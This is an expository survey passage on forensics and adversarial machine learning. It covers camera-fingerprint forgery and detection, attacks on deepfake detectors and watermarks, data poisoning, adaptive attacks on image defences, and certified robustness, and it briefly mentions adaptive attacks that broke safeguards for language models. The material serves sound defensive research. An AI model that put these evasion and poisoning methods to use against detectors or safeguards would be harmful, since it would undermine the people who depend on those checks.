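To test a new picture J, the analyst computes the correlation between its residual and J × K̂. The correlations are tiny, but they are detectable because a picture has so many pixels. In *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2017) used crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, for which chance correlations would typically be about 0.001 if the noise in each pixel were independent. They set the threshold at 0.0046. Only 0.1% of pictures from other cameras exceeded it, and almost all of the 2,000 pictures from the right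 camera passed.

In *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics*, Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari (2024) describe a test on over a million pictures from 150 camera models. Cameras of the same model were no easier to confuse than others, but lower picture quality made the method less accurate. Another study they cite concluded that the fingerprint cannot identify the source of pictures shared on social media. Many phones now combine and process several exposures, which Barni and colleagues warn breaks many of the assumptions behind such methods.

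A camera's owner can estimate its fingerprint from evenly lit pictures and divide it out of any photograph before publishing it. Böhme and Kirchner note that this has honest uses, such as protecting a whistle-blower.

### Planting a fingerprint

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, study a forger, Eve, who wants to frame a camera owner, Alice. Eve collects N pictures that Alice has posted online, estimates the fingerprint of Alice's camera from them, and adds it to a picture J from a different camera:

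J′ = J × (1 + αK̂), rounded to whole brightness values

If H0 is "Alice's camera took this picture", a forgery that passes is a miss. (Goljan and colleagues treat a match as the alarm, so they call it a false alarm.)

Eve has to choose the strength α carefully, because a fingerprint that is too weak fails the test and one that is too strong looks suspicious. The compression settings and the traces of colour processing also have to suit Alice's camera, so Eve does best to start with a camera of the same model. Eve can largely ignore that camera's own fingerprint if nobody else has pictures from it. In the experiments, the procedure typically changed a pixel by 0.6 to 0.7 of one brightness level out of 255, which is too little to see.

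### The triangle test

Alice can defend herself because Eve's copy of the fingerprint is imperfect. Averaging N pictures reduces the unrelated noise from each one but doesn't remove it, so the forgery contains a faint trace of every stolen picture. Alice probably still has those pictures, though she doesn't know which ones Eve took.

The triangle test compares three things: a candidate picture I, the forgery J′, and a clean fingerprint K̂_A that Alice makes from new photographs. If Eve never used I, then I and J′ have only the camera's fingerprint in common, and Alice can predict how strongly their residuals should correlate:

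expected correlation = corr(I, K̂_A) × corr(J′, K̂_A) × μ / q²

Here μ corrects for how similarly the fingerprint appears in the two pictures, and q is the quality of Alice's fingerprint. Fifteen photographs of a plain surface gave a q of 0.806. If both correlations on the right are 0.10 and μ is 1, the expected value is about 0.015, so a measured correlation of 0.030 would suggest that Eve used I.

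Alice also needs to know how far the measured value strays from the prediction by chance, so she runs the test on pictures that Eve can't have had. Goljan and colleagues used 669 of these and set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag one innocent picture in 1,000. They forged six pictures and measured the share of the stolen ones that Alice would identify:

| Pictures Eve stole | Stolen pictures identified, across the six forgeries |
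|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 50 | 60% to 100% |
| 100 | 20% to 76% |

The lowest figures come from a photograph that was more than a quarter overexposed sky. Fully saturated pixels don't carry the fingerprint, and the prediction didn't account for that.

Alice doesn't need to identify every stolen picture. Even if the test identifies only 20% of them, she would find 20 of the 100, while 1,000 innocent candidates would produce about one false match. She can also test candidates together. For one forgery made from 100 stolen pictures, the test identified 48% of them individually, but when Alice pooled the evidence from 40 candidates, about half of them stolen, she detected the forgery 99% of the time.

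Even if Alice has none of the stolen pictures, the triangle test works on two forgeries that Eve made with the same copied fingerprint, because both contain the fingerprint's flaws. When Eve had stolen 100 pictures, the test detected 40% to 85% of second forgeries.

### A copy attack designed to pass the triangle test

Li and colleagues changed how Eve builds the copy. She now cuts the target picture into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. For each block, she picks ten of the stolen pictures at random, estimates that part of the fingerprint from them alone, and plants it. She also searches for the strength α that changes each block by a set amount, typically 0.8 of a brightness level, so she no longer has to guess α by reference to Alice's true fingerprint.

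The table compares the two attacks when Eve's camera is the same model as Alice's. The triangle test again flags one innocent picture in 1,000.

| Pictures Eve stole | Stolen pictures identified: old attack | New attack | Second forgeries identified: old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 | 92% | 54% | 100% | 63% |
| 300 | 67% | 7% | 100% | 25% |

The new attack still passed the camera test more than 99% of the time.

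Li and colleagues credit the improvement to scattering the noise of each stolen picture across the forgery, but the limit on visible change probably matters more. A fingerprint made from ten pictures is noisier than one made from 100, so Eve has to plant it more weakly to stay within the limit, and that weakens the traces of the stolen pictures too. Scattering can't explain the whole improvement, because with 100 stolen pictures, each one appears in only a tenth of the blocks but leaves ten times as much of its noise there, since Eve averages ten pictures per block instead of 100.

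The triangle test also remains more useful than the 7% figure suggests. If Alice still has all 300 stolen pictures, she would identify about 22 of them, while a set of 300 innocent pictures would produce at least one false match less than a third of the time. To reduce the number Alice identifies, Eve has to plant the fingerprint more weakly. When the typical change was 0.45 of a brightness level, Alice identified under 1% of the 300, but only 93% of the forgeries passed the camera test.

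Alice can also check whether the forgery lacks the finest parts of the fingerprint. Eve usually works from compressed pictures, which have lost those parts, while Alice can take uncompressed ones. *A Framework of Camera Source Identification Bayesian Game* (2017) proposes a test that uses the forgery's noise level and needs no pool of candidate pictures. The paper models the contest as a game in which the forger tries to make the fingerprint convincing while limiting the traces left by planting it.

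### A game about deleted video frames

*Temporal Forensics and Anti-Forensics for Motion Compensated Video* (Stamm, Lin and Liu, 2012) had already studied this kind of trade-off in video, where a forger might cut a few incriminating seconds from a recording.

Video compression stores an occasional frame in full and describes the frames after it as changes from earlier ones. A full frame and the frames that depend on it form a group. If a forger deletes some frames and saves the video again, each new group can contain frames from two old groups. Prediction across the old boundary is slightly less accurate, so the prediction error jumps at regular intervals, which an analyst can look for.

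The forger can hide the jumps by storing a less accurate description of how objects move from frame to frame, which raises the prediction error of the other frames to match. But a second detector can estimate the motion again and compare it with the description in the file, and it finds more evidence of hiding when the forger has hidden the deletion better.

The forger therefore chooses how strongly to hide the jumps. The analyst has a limit on total false alarms and chooses how to divide it between the two detectors. An invented example with a limit of 10% shows how this works. The table gives the chance that at least one detector catches the forgery:

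| Analyst's false-alarm allowance | No hiding | Partial hiding | Full hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the deletion detector | 95% | 55% | 10% |
| Split between the two | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| All on the hiding detector | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Splitting the allowance, for the analyst, and partial hiding, for the forger, are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The detection rate is 60%. In the original game the analyst moves first, but in this example the order makes no difference, because neither player could gain from seeing the other's move.

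In the dissertation *Digital Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics*, Stamm (2012) computes the equilibrium strength and split for a series of false-alarm limits and plots the detection rates as a curve. This curve shows the detection rate an analyst can count on when the forger adjusts the hiding to suit the detectors, whereas an ordinary curve of detections against false alarms assumes a forger who doesn't react.

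Barni and Tondi object that the form of the attack is fixed in advance, so the forger can choose only its settings. A forger has other options. For example, if every group has 12 frames, deleting exactly the first 12 keeps the old and new groups aligned and leaves no jumps to hide. The analyst could likewise add a third detector. The source identification game avoids this problem on the forger's side by allowing any change within a distortion limit, but it restricts the analyst to counting symbols.

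### Detectors for synthetic media

The first deepfake videos date from 2017, according to Barni and colleagues, and researchers soon had large collections of manipulated media with which to train neural networks to detect manipulation. Compression reduces the accuracy of these networks much less than that of older methods. On FaceForensics++, a 2019 benchmark of videos with manipulated faces, the best network's accuracy fell from 99.3% on uncompressed video to 81.0% on heavily compressed video, while the accuracy of a classifier using hand-designed features fell from 97.6% to 56.0%.

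Those networks had been trained on the same kinds of manipulation they were tested on. Barni and colleagues note that detectors are known to perform poorly on unfamiliar generators, and Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark published in 2025, shows how serious this weakness is. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had come across online in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It scores detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

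The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A drop that large would take a detector from an AUC near 1 to about chance. Commercial detectors, and open-source ones fine-tuned on the new material, did better but didn't match human forensic analysts. Generators have changed a great deal since 2024, so a detector not retrained since then probably does worse today.

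The material in that benchmark did not have to be designed to fool a detector, and detectors do much worse on material that is. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid attacked an image detector with an AUC of 0.95. With full access to the detector, they reduced its AUC to 0.0005 by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, an invisible change. The detector then scored nearly every fake as less suspicious than nearly every real photograph. With no access, they reduced the AUC to 0.22.

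More recent detectors have the same weakness. RAID, a 2025 dataset, contains 72,000 synthetic images altered to fool a set of seven detectors at once, and the alterations often fooled other detectors too. A forger with a surrogate detector therefore often doesn't need to know which detector the analyst uses.

A forger can also build the attack into the generator. Generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, are trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Barni, Stamm and Tondi warned that a forger could use the same training to make a generator that imitates forensic traces as well as visible content. When they wrote, someone had already trained a generator to remove the traces of a common smoothing filter.

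Many of these attacks work because the detector relies on faint pixel-level traces, which a forger can change without affecting what people see. Barni and colleagues describe a shift to evidence that is harder to alter, such as whether the person in a video looks and moves like the person it supposedly shows. Like the differential detectors for passport morphs, this check needs trusted recordings for comparison. It also can't be used on fakes that don't depict a particular person, such as a fake photograph of a flood.

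### Marking content in advance

All the detectors described so far look for traces that nobody left on purpose. The defender can instead mark content beforehand. The defender then moves first in the game, and the attacker has to remove or forge a mark that the defender designed.

One approach is to mark genuine content. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of a picture's origin. Any later change to the picture or the record invalidates the signature. The analyst no longer needs a statistical model of authentic pictures, and forging the signature itself is practically impossible without the signer's secret key.

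Attackers can bypass the signature instead. Böhme and Kirchner mention the analogue hole, in which a forger photographs a print or screen showing the forged picture. A signing camera would then correctly certify that it took the photograph. The signing software can also be faulty. In 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user found that one of its cameras, in multiple-exposure mode, would sign a picture taken by a different camera.

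The most common problem is that pictures lack a signature, because many websites discard the attached record when they process an upload and most existing cameras never create one. A missing signature is therefore little evidence of whether a picture is genuine. Böhme and Kirchner doubted in 2012 that a closed system of trustworthy cameras would be affordable or politically acceptable. C2PA avoids part of that objection by being voluntary, but this is also why so many genuine pictures lack a signature.

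The other approach marks generated content with a watermark, a signal hidden in the picture or sound, which can survive when a website discards the attached record. The classic method, which Barni and colleagues trace to military radio, spreads a weak signal over many values. Suppose the defender adds a secret pattern of +1s and −1s to 10,000 brightness values that otherwise have a standard deviation of about 20. To check for the mark, the defender multiplies each value's deviation from the average by the matching entry in the pattern, then averages the results. This gives about 1 if the mark is present and about 0 if it isn't. The standard error is about 0.2, so the mark stands out by five standard errors even though it is invisible in any single pixel.

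Because the watermark pattern is random and secret, the defender can calculate the false alarm rate without knowing the distribution of authentic pictures. Forensic analysts can't do this. Modern watermarks for generated images use neural networks or alter the generation process, but they also depend on a signal that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

Attackers can remove such marks without knowing the pattern. UnMarker, an attack that researchers at the University of Waterloo presented in 2025, works without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. It disturbs the parts of an image's frequency spectrum where a robust watermark has to be. The researchers tested it on seven schemes, and the most resistant detected only 43% of its marks afterwards. Barni and colleagues report that in commercial deployments, pirates of live sport use a simpler method, blending several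 copies of a broadcast that each carry a different mark.

A forger may also want to add a mark. Goljan and colleagues point out that a camera's fingerprint is in effect a spread-spectrum watermark, and that Eve's attack on Alice is a version of an older attack that copies watermarks from one picture to another. Someone could make real evidence look synthetic by copying an AI generator's watermark onto a genuine photograph. If a detector treats the watermark as proof of generation, adding it to a genuine photograph causes a false alarm, while removing it from a generated image causes a miss.

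Watermarks also depend on whoever runs the generator cooperating, and anyone who downloads an open model can usually switch the marking off. Suppose 60% of synthetic pictures start with a watermark and 80% of those marks survive until someone checks. Then 52% of synthetic pictures arrive unmarked. If half of all the pictures an analyst receives are synthetic, finding no watermark only lowers the chance that a given picture is synthetic from 50% to 34%, so the analyst still has to look for traces.

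## Testing a detector against attackers who adapt

Before they are used, forgery detectors and spam filters are usually tested by cross-validation, which assumes that future inputs will resemble the data already collected. A high score therefore shows only that the detector catches attacks made against earlier detectors. In a test of this sort, the plain filter in Dalvi's experiment caught 80% of spam, but it caught none once the spammer could add words chosen to beat it.

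Solving the game would give a better estimate, but for most real detectors nobody can list all the strategies, let alone find an equilibrium. A security test instead solves a small part of the game. The defender chooses a detector, simulates how one specified attacker would respond, and measures the damage. A defender who does this for several detectors and keeps the best one is playing a Stackelberg game with only a few moves.

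### Specifying the attacker

Biggio, Fumera and Roli set out a general procedure in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. The tester starts by describing the attacker:

| | What the tester specifies | Choice in the spam study |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Getting bad inputs through, blocking good ones or extracting private information, for one target or for many | Get as much spam through as possible |
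| Knowledge | Training data, features, algorithm, parameters, and any feedback from the detector | The features, the type of filter and all its weights |
| Capability | Which training or test inputs the attacker controls, and how far they can change | Up to a fixed number of words in every spam message |
| Strategy | The best attack, given the rest | Change the words with the largest weights |

The tester then builds a data set that contains the attack. If the attacker alters only some of the spam, its distribution is a mixture:

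P(x | spam) = P(x | spam, altered) · P(altered | spam) + P(x | spam, unaltered) · P(unaltered | spam)

For each item in the new set, the procedure randomly draws a class, then draws whether the attacker altered the item, and then picks a sample at random from the matching pool. If 60% of the mail is spam and the attacker alters a quarter of the spam, a set of 1,000 messages will contain about 400 legitimate messages, 450 unaltered spam messages and 150 altered ones. The same procedure produces poisoned training data.

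The rest is an ordinary test, except that the tester repeats it with increasingly strong attacks and plots the detector's performance against attack strength. The curve starts at zero strength, where the attacker can change nothing and the result is that of the ordinary test.

Huang and colleagues had already described learning as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker, who may know which one, then chooses how to corrupt the training and test data.

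### Eight filters with almost the same score

In the spam study, Biggio, Fumera and Roli took the first 20,000 messages by date from the TREC 2007 collection, trained on the first half and tested on the second. They compared eight filters, four using a linear SVM and four using logistic regression, with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words each. They scored each filter by the area under its curve of detections against false alarms, counting only false alarm rates up to 10%.

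Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so a designer could have picked any of them. Their results differed once the spammer could add or disguise words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength, although no filter caught any spam after 30 to 50 changes per message.

Two filters that perform equally well in an ordinary test can perform differently once a spammer adapts. Suppose both flag messages that score above 3. The first gives three suspicious words the weights 4, 1 and 1, and the second gives each of them 2, so a message with all three words scores 6 on both. If the spammer removes the word that the first filter weights at 4, the message scores 2 on the first filter, which passes it, and 4 on the second, which still flags it. Spreading the weight over 20,000 words presumably helped the winning filter in the same way.

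### A perfect fake finger

The researchers tested a verifier that combines a face and a fingerprint, using a public set of match scores from 517 people, with 266,772 impostor attempts. They fitted a likelihood-ratio rule to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They simulated an impostor with a perfect fake of one trait, which scored the same as the real trait.

At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the rule accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors, about 10% of impostors with a perfect fake face, and about 70% of those with a perfect fake fingerprint. Testing with ordinary impostors did not reveal that one trait could nearly determine the decision by itself. But the 70% figure may not apply to any real impostor, because actual fake fingerprints were later found to score well below genuine ones.

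### The better model, until someone poisons it

The third study tested an anomaly detector, which flags unusual network traffic as a possible break-in. The detector has to retrain on recent data as normal traffic changes, which gives an attacker a chance to poison the training data.

The detector in this study represented each packet by how often each of the 256 byte values occurred in it. An attacker can shuffle the bytes of a malicious packet to make it harmless while keeping the same byte frequencies. If the detector trains on enough of these shuffled packets, it will classify the original malicious packet as normal.

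The designer had to choose a setting, γ, that controls how quickly the similarity between two packets falls with the distance between their features:

similarity = exp(−γ · distance²)

At a squared distance of 10, the similarity is 0.90 if γ is 0.01 and 0.007 if γ is 0.5. Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets from a web server and on the attacker's packets. They tested it on 20,000 legitimate packets from the next day and 205 malicious ones.

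With clean training data, γ = 0.5 was slightly better than γ = 0.01, but it was already worse when about 1% of the packets were poisoned. Performance at γ = 0.01 hardly changed until the poisoned share passed 30%. A high γ makes the detector draw a tight boundary around each training packet, so a few injected packets create their own small region of "normal" traffic. With a low γ, each packet's score depends on nearly all the training data, so a few bad packets have little effect. The designer should therefore choose 0.01, unless an attacker cannot realistically supply 1% of the training data.

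The poisoning in this test happens all at once, but a real attacker can spread it over months. Huang and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" attack on a detector of unusual traffic volumes, in which the attacker adds a little extra traffic and increases it by 1% to 15% a week. Faster increases made the detector miss far more attacks within a few weeks, while slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

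### Neural networks and useless gradients

Researchers who defend neural networks against small changes to images have found several times that a defence can stop the standard attack without making the network any safer. The attack follows the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's error. The attacker takes a small step that raises the error, brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit, and repeats. A defence can stop this process by making the gradient useless.

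Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Raising a pixel from 52 to 53 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack stalls. But raising it to 56 changes the rounded value from 50 to 60. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) bypassed such defences by running the real defence forwards but ignoring the rounding when they computed the gradient. If a defence changed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes.

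They examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on useless gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Five of the seven were left with an accuracy of 5% or less. Adversarial training held up much better, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each value by about 8 levels out of 255. It chooses the network's weights θ to solve

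minimise over θ: average of [ max over allowed changes δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

This is a zero-sum Stackelberg game, with a gradient attack standing in for the attacker's best response.

Two years later, nearly every new defence came with a test against an attack supposedly designed for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen of these defences and found that all were weaker than claimed.

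One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A minute change to the picture could alter which values were kept, so the output changed abruptly and the gradient was valid only over tiny distances. Combined with adversarial training, this defence had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each picture, and the accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

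Another defence added noise to each picture and flagged it if the class scores shifted suspiciously. Its makers had tried an attack that allowed for the noise, and they reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks. But that attack made the network as confident as possible in the wrong label, and excessive confidence was one of the signs the detector picked up. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its class scores matched those of a genuine picture from another class. The detector then caught 17% of attacks. When the attack also allowed for the noise, the detector caught none, although it still flagged some genuine pictures.

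No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark to test that claim by measuring whether language models can break published image defences on their own. The claim may no longer hold, because models have become much better at programming since 2020.

### Image classifiers in 2026

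RobustBench, the main public ranking of image defences, runs AutoAttack on every model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as four attacks with fixed settings. Three use gradients, and the fourth uses only the network's output scores.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 ranked models, none published after 2024, with ordinary classifiers. These are the averages for three of the four rankings:

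| Images and limit on each value | Ranked models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 93.6% accurate without an attack and 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack, up from 47% in 2018. It still gets about a quarter of pictures wrong when attackers make changes too small to notice. Without an attack, it is also 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Even if the ordinary model got every attacked picture wrong, it would make fewer mistakes overall as long as attackers altered less than about 7% of the pictures. The robust model is therefore worth using only if attacks are common or especially harmful.

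The result depends on the attack, even with the same limit. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) ran two attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One classifier scored 48.4% under a 100-step gradient attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can also be too weak, because it doesn't adapt to the defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that give the network extra "dummy" labels. The standard attack is designed to cause any label other than the right one, so it moves the picture towards a dummy label, which does the defender no harm. The ranking then overstates the defence's robustness, and only an attack that accounts for the dummy labels can reveal this.

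Defences against attackers who can only query a model have been tested less against adaptive attacks. Some of these defences alter the scores that the attacker sees without changing the final label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) found that adaptive attacks could get past even the best of these. In October, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposed a defence that biases the scores in a fixed way, so that an attacker can't remove the bias by averaging repeated queries. The defence was tested against only two adaptive attacks, both chosen by its designers, and did better than two earlier defences against the more successful one.

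Some defences survive adaptive attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker adds to a scene to mislead an object detector. Adaptive attacks easily got past a defence called SAC, but another, PAD, remained robust. Safeguards for language models have fared no better than the early image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking twelve of them, fully or substantially, with adaptive attacks.

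### What a failed attack proves

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack shows a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A test result is therefore an upper limit on security. If an attack within the rules lowers accuracy to 45%, accuracy against the best attacker is 45% or lower.

Running more attacks lowers this limit, especially if the tester counts a picture as a failure when any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack defeats a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures and another defeats it on 55. The stronger attack alone leaves an accuracy of 45%. If both attacks succeed on 25 of the pictures, at least one succeeds on 70, so an attacker who tries both reduces accuracy to 30%.

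When an attack fails, the tester first has to find out whether the attack was any good. Athalye and colleagues list several checks. An attacker with no limit on changes should always succeed, because they could replace the whole picture. Raising the limit should make attacks more successful. An attacker who sees only the outputs shouldn't do better than one who sees the whole model, and random guessing shouldn't find weaknesses that gradient-based attacks miss. Passing these checks rules out some bad tests but doesn't prove that the defence works.

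### Guarantees and the changes they cover

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the detector's decision. For a linear spam filter, simple arithmetic is enough. If a message scores 6 above the threshold and the five most effective word changes lower the score by 5 in total, no spammer limited to five changes can get it through. The attack in Biggio, Fumera and Roli's spam study made the most effective word changes allowed, so when it failed on a message, no other attack with the same limit could have succeeded on that message. This proof doesn't cover other kinds of change, such as a language model rewriting the whole message.

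For neural networks, the most widely used method is randomized smoothing. If the noise added to each copy of the image is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets a share p of the copies' votes, the label can't change as long as the total change stays below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the total change is the square root of the sum of squared changes. (In practice the defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.) With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changed them all equally would have to stay below about three quarters of one brightness level out of 255. The ImageNet ranking allows four levels, for a total change of about 6.1.

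That is consistent with the complaint in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see. Still, a certificate and an attack together can narrow the range for a detector's true accuracy under attack. If 35% of pictures are correctly classified and certified for a given limit on changes, and the best known attack within that limit leaves 50% accuracy, the true accuracy is between 35% and 50%.

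An attacker can also leave the certified set. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes a larger change that people still don't notice. The altered picture gets the wrong label and a "spoofed" certificate. The certificate is technically correct, since it guarantees only that small changes to the altered picture won't change its label, not that the label is right.

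### From features to working objects

The tests in the three case studies simulated attacks by changing numbers, without sending real emails, moulding fake fingers or transmitting network packets. NIST reports that attacks designed for images often produce impossible inputs in network security, where features depend on one another. For example, a simulated attacker might lower a message's total size without removing any of its parts. A defender who prepares for such an attack loses accuracy without gaining protection against real ones.

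The gap between the simulated attack and a real one is narrowest in the intrusion study, because shuffling bytes does produce a packet with the required features. It is wider for spam, because disguising "free" as "fr3e" removes one feature but may add another, and a message with 50 disguised words may no longer work as an advertisement. It is widest for the perfect fingerprint, because the researchers represented it by a score and didn't consider what an impostor would have to make.

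Physical attacks also have to work when captured by a camera. NIST cites printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition, and stickers that misled road-sign classifiers under varying conditions. Attackers optimise over many simulated angles and lighting conditions at once, using the same averaging that defeats randomised defences.

Tests on features can underestimate attackers too, because real attackers use changes that the tester never listed. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. They found that attackers had altered 100 of them to evade the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and never by following gradients. In another case, US prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face check in a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

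### What NIST recommends

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as Biggio, Fumera and Roli do. Its definition of an attacker with full knowledge includes one who knows about the defence and adapts to it. NIST wants researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves and to consider attacks nobody has used yet.

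NIST names three approaches that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. The first two reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the third is too slow for large networks. NIST also cites a proof that detecting altered inputs and classifying them correctly are equally hard.

NIST also complains that papers on defences routinely use different assumptions and methods, so their results can't be compared. It suggests plotting robustness against accuracy and other desirable properties, so that readers can see when a gain on one measure comes with a loss on another. The guidance is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. NIST still recommends testing before deployment, since blocking the easy attacks may be enough to stop many attackers, but it advises organisations with a lot at stake to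 consider other safeguards as well. The phishing detector, for example, passed its uncertain cases to human analysts.
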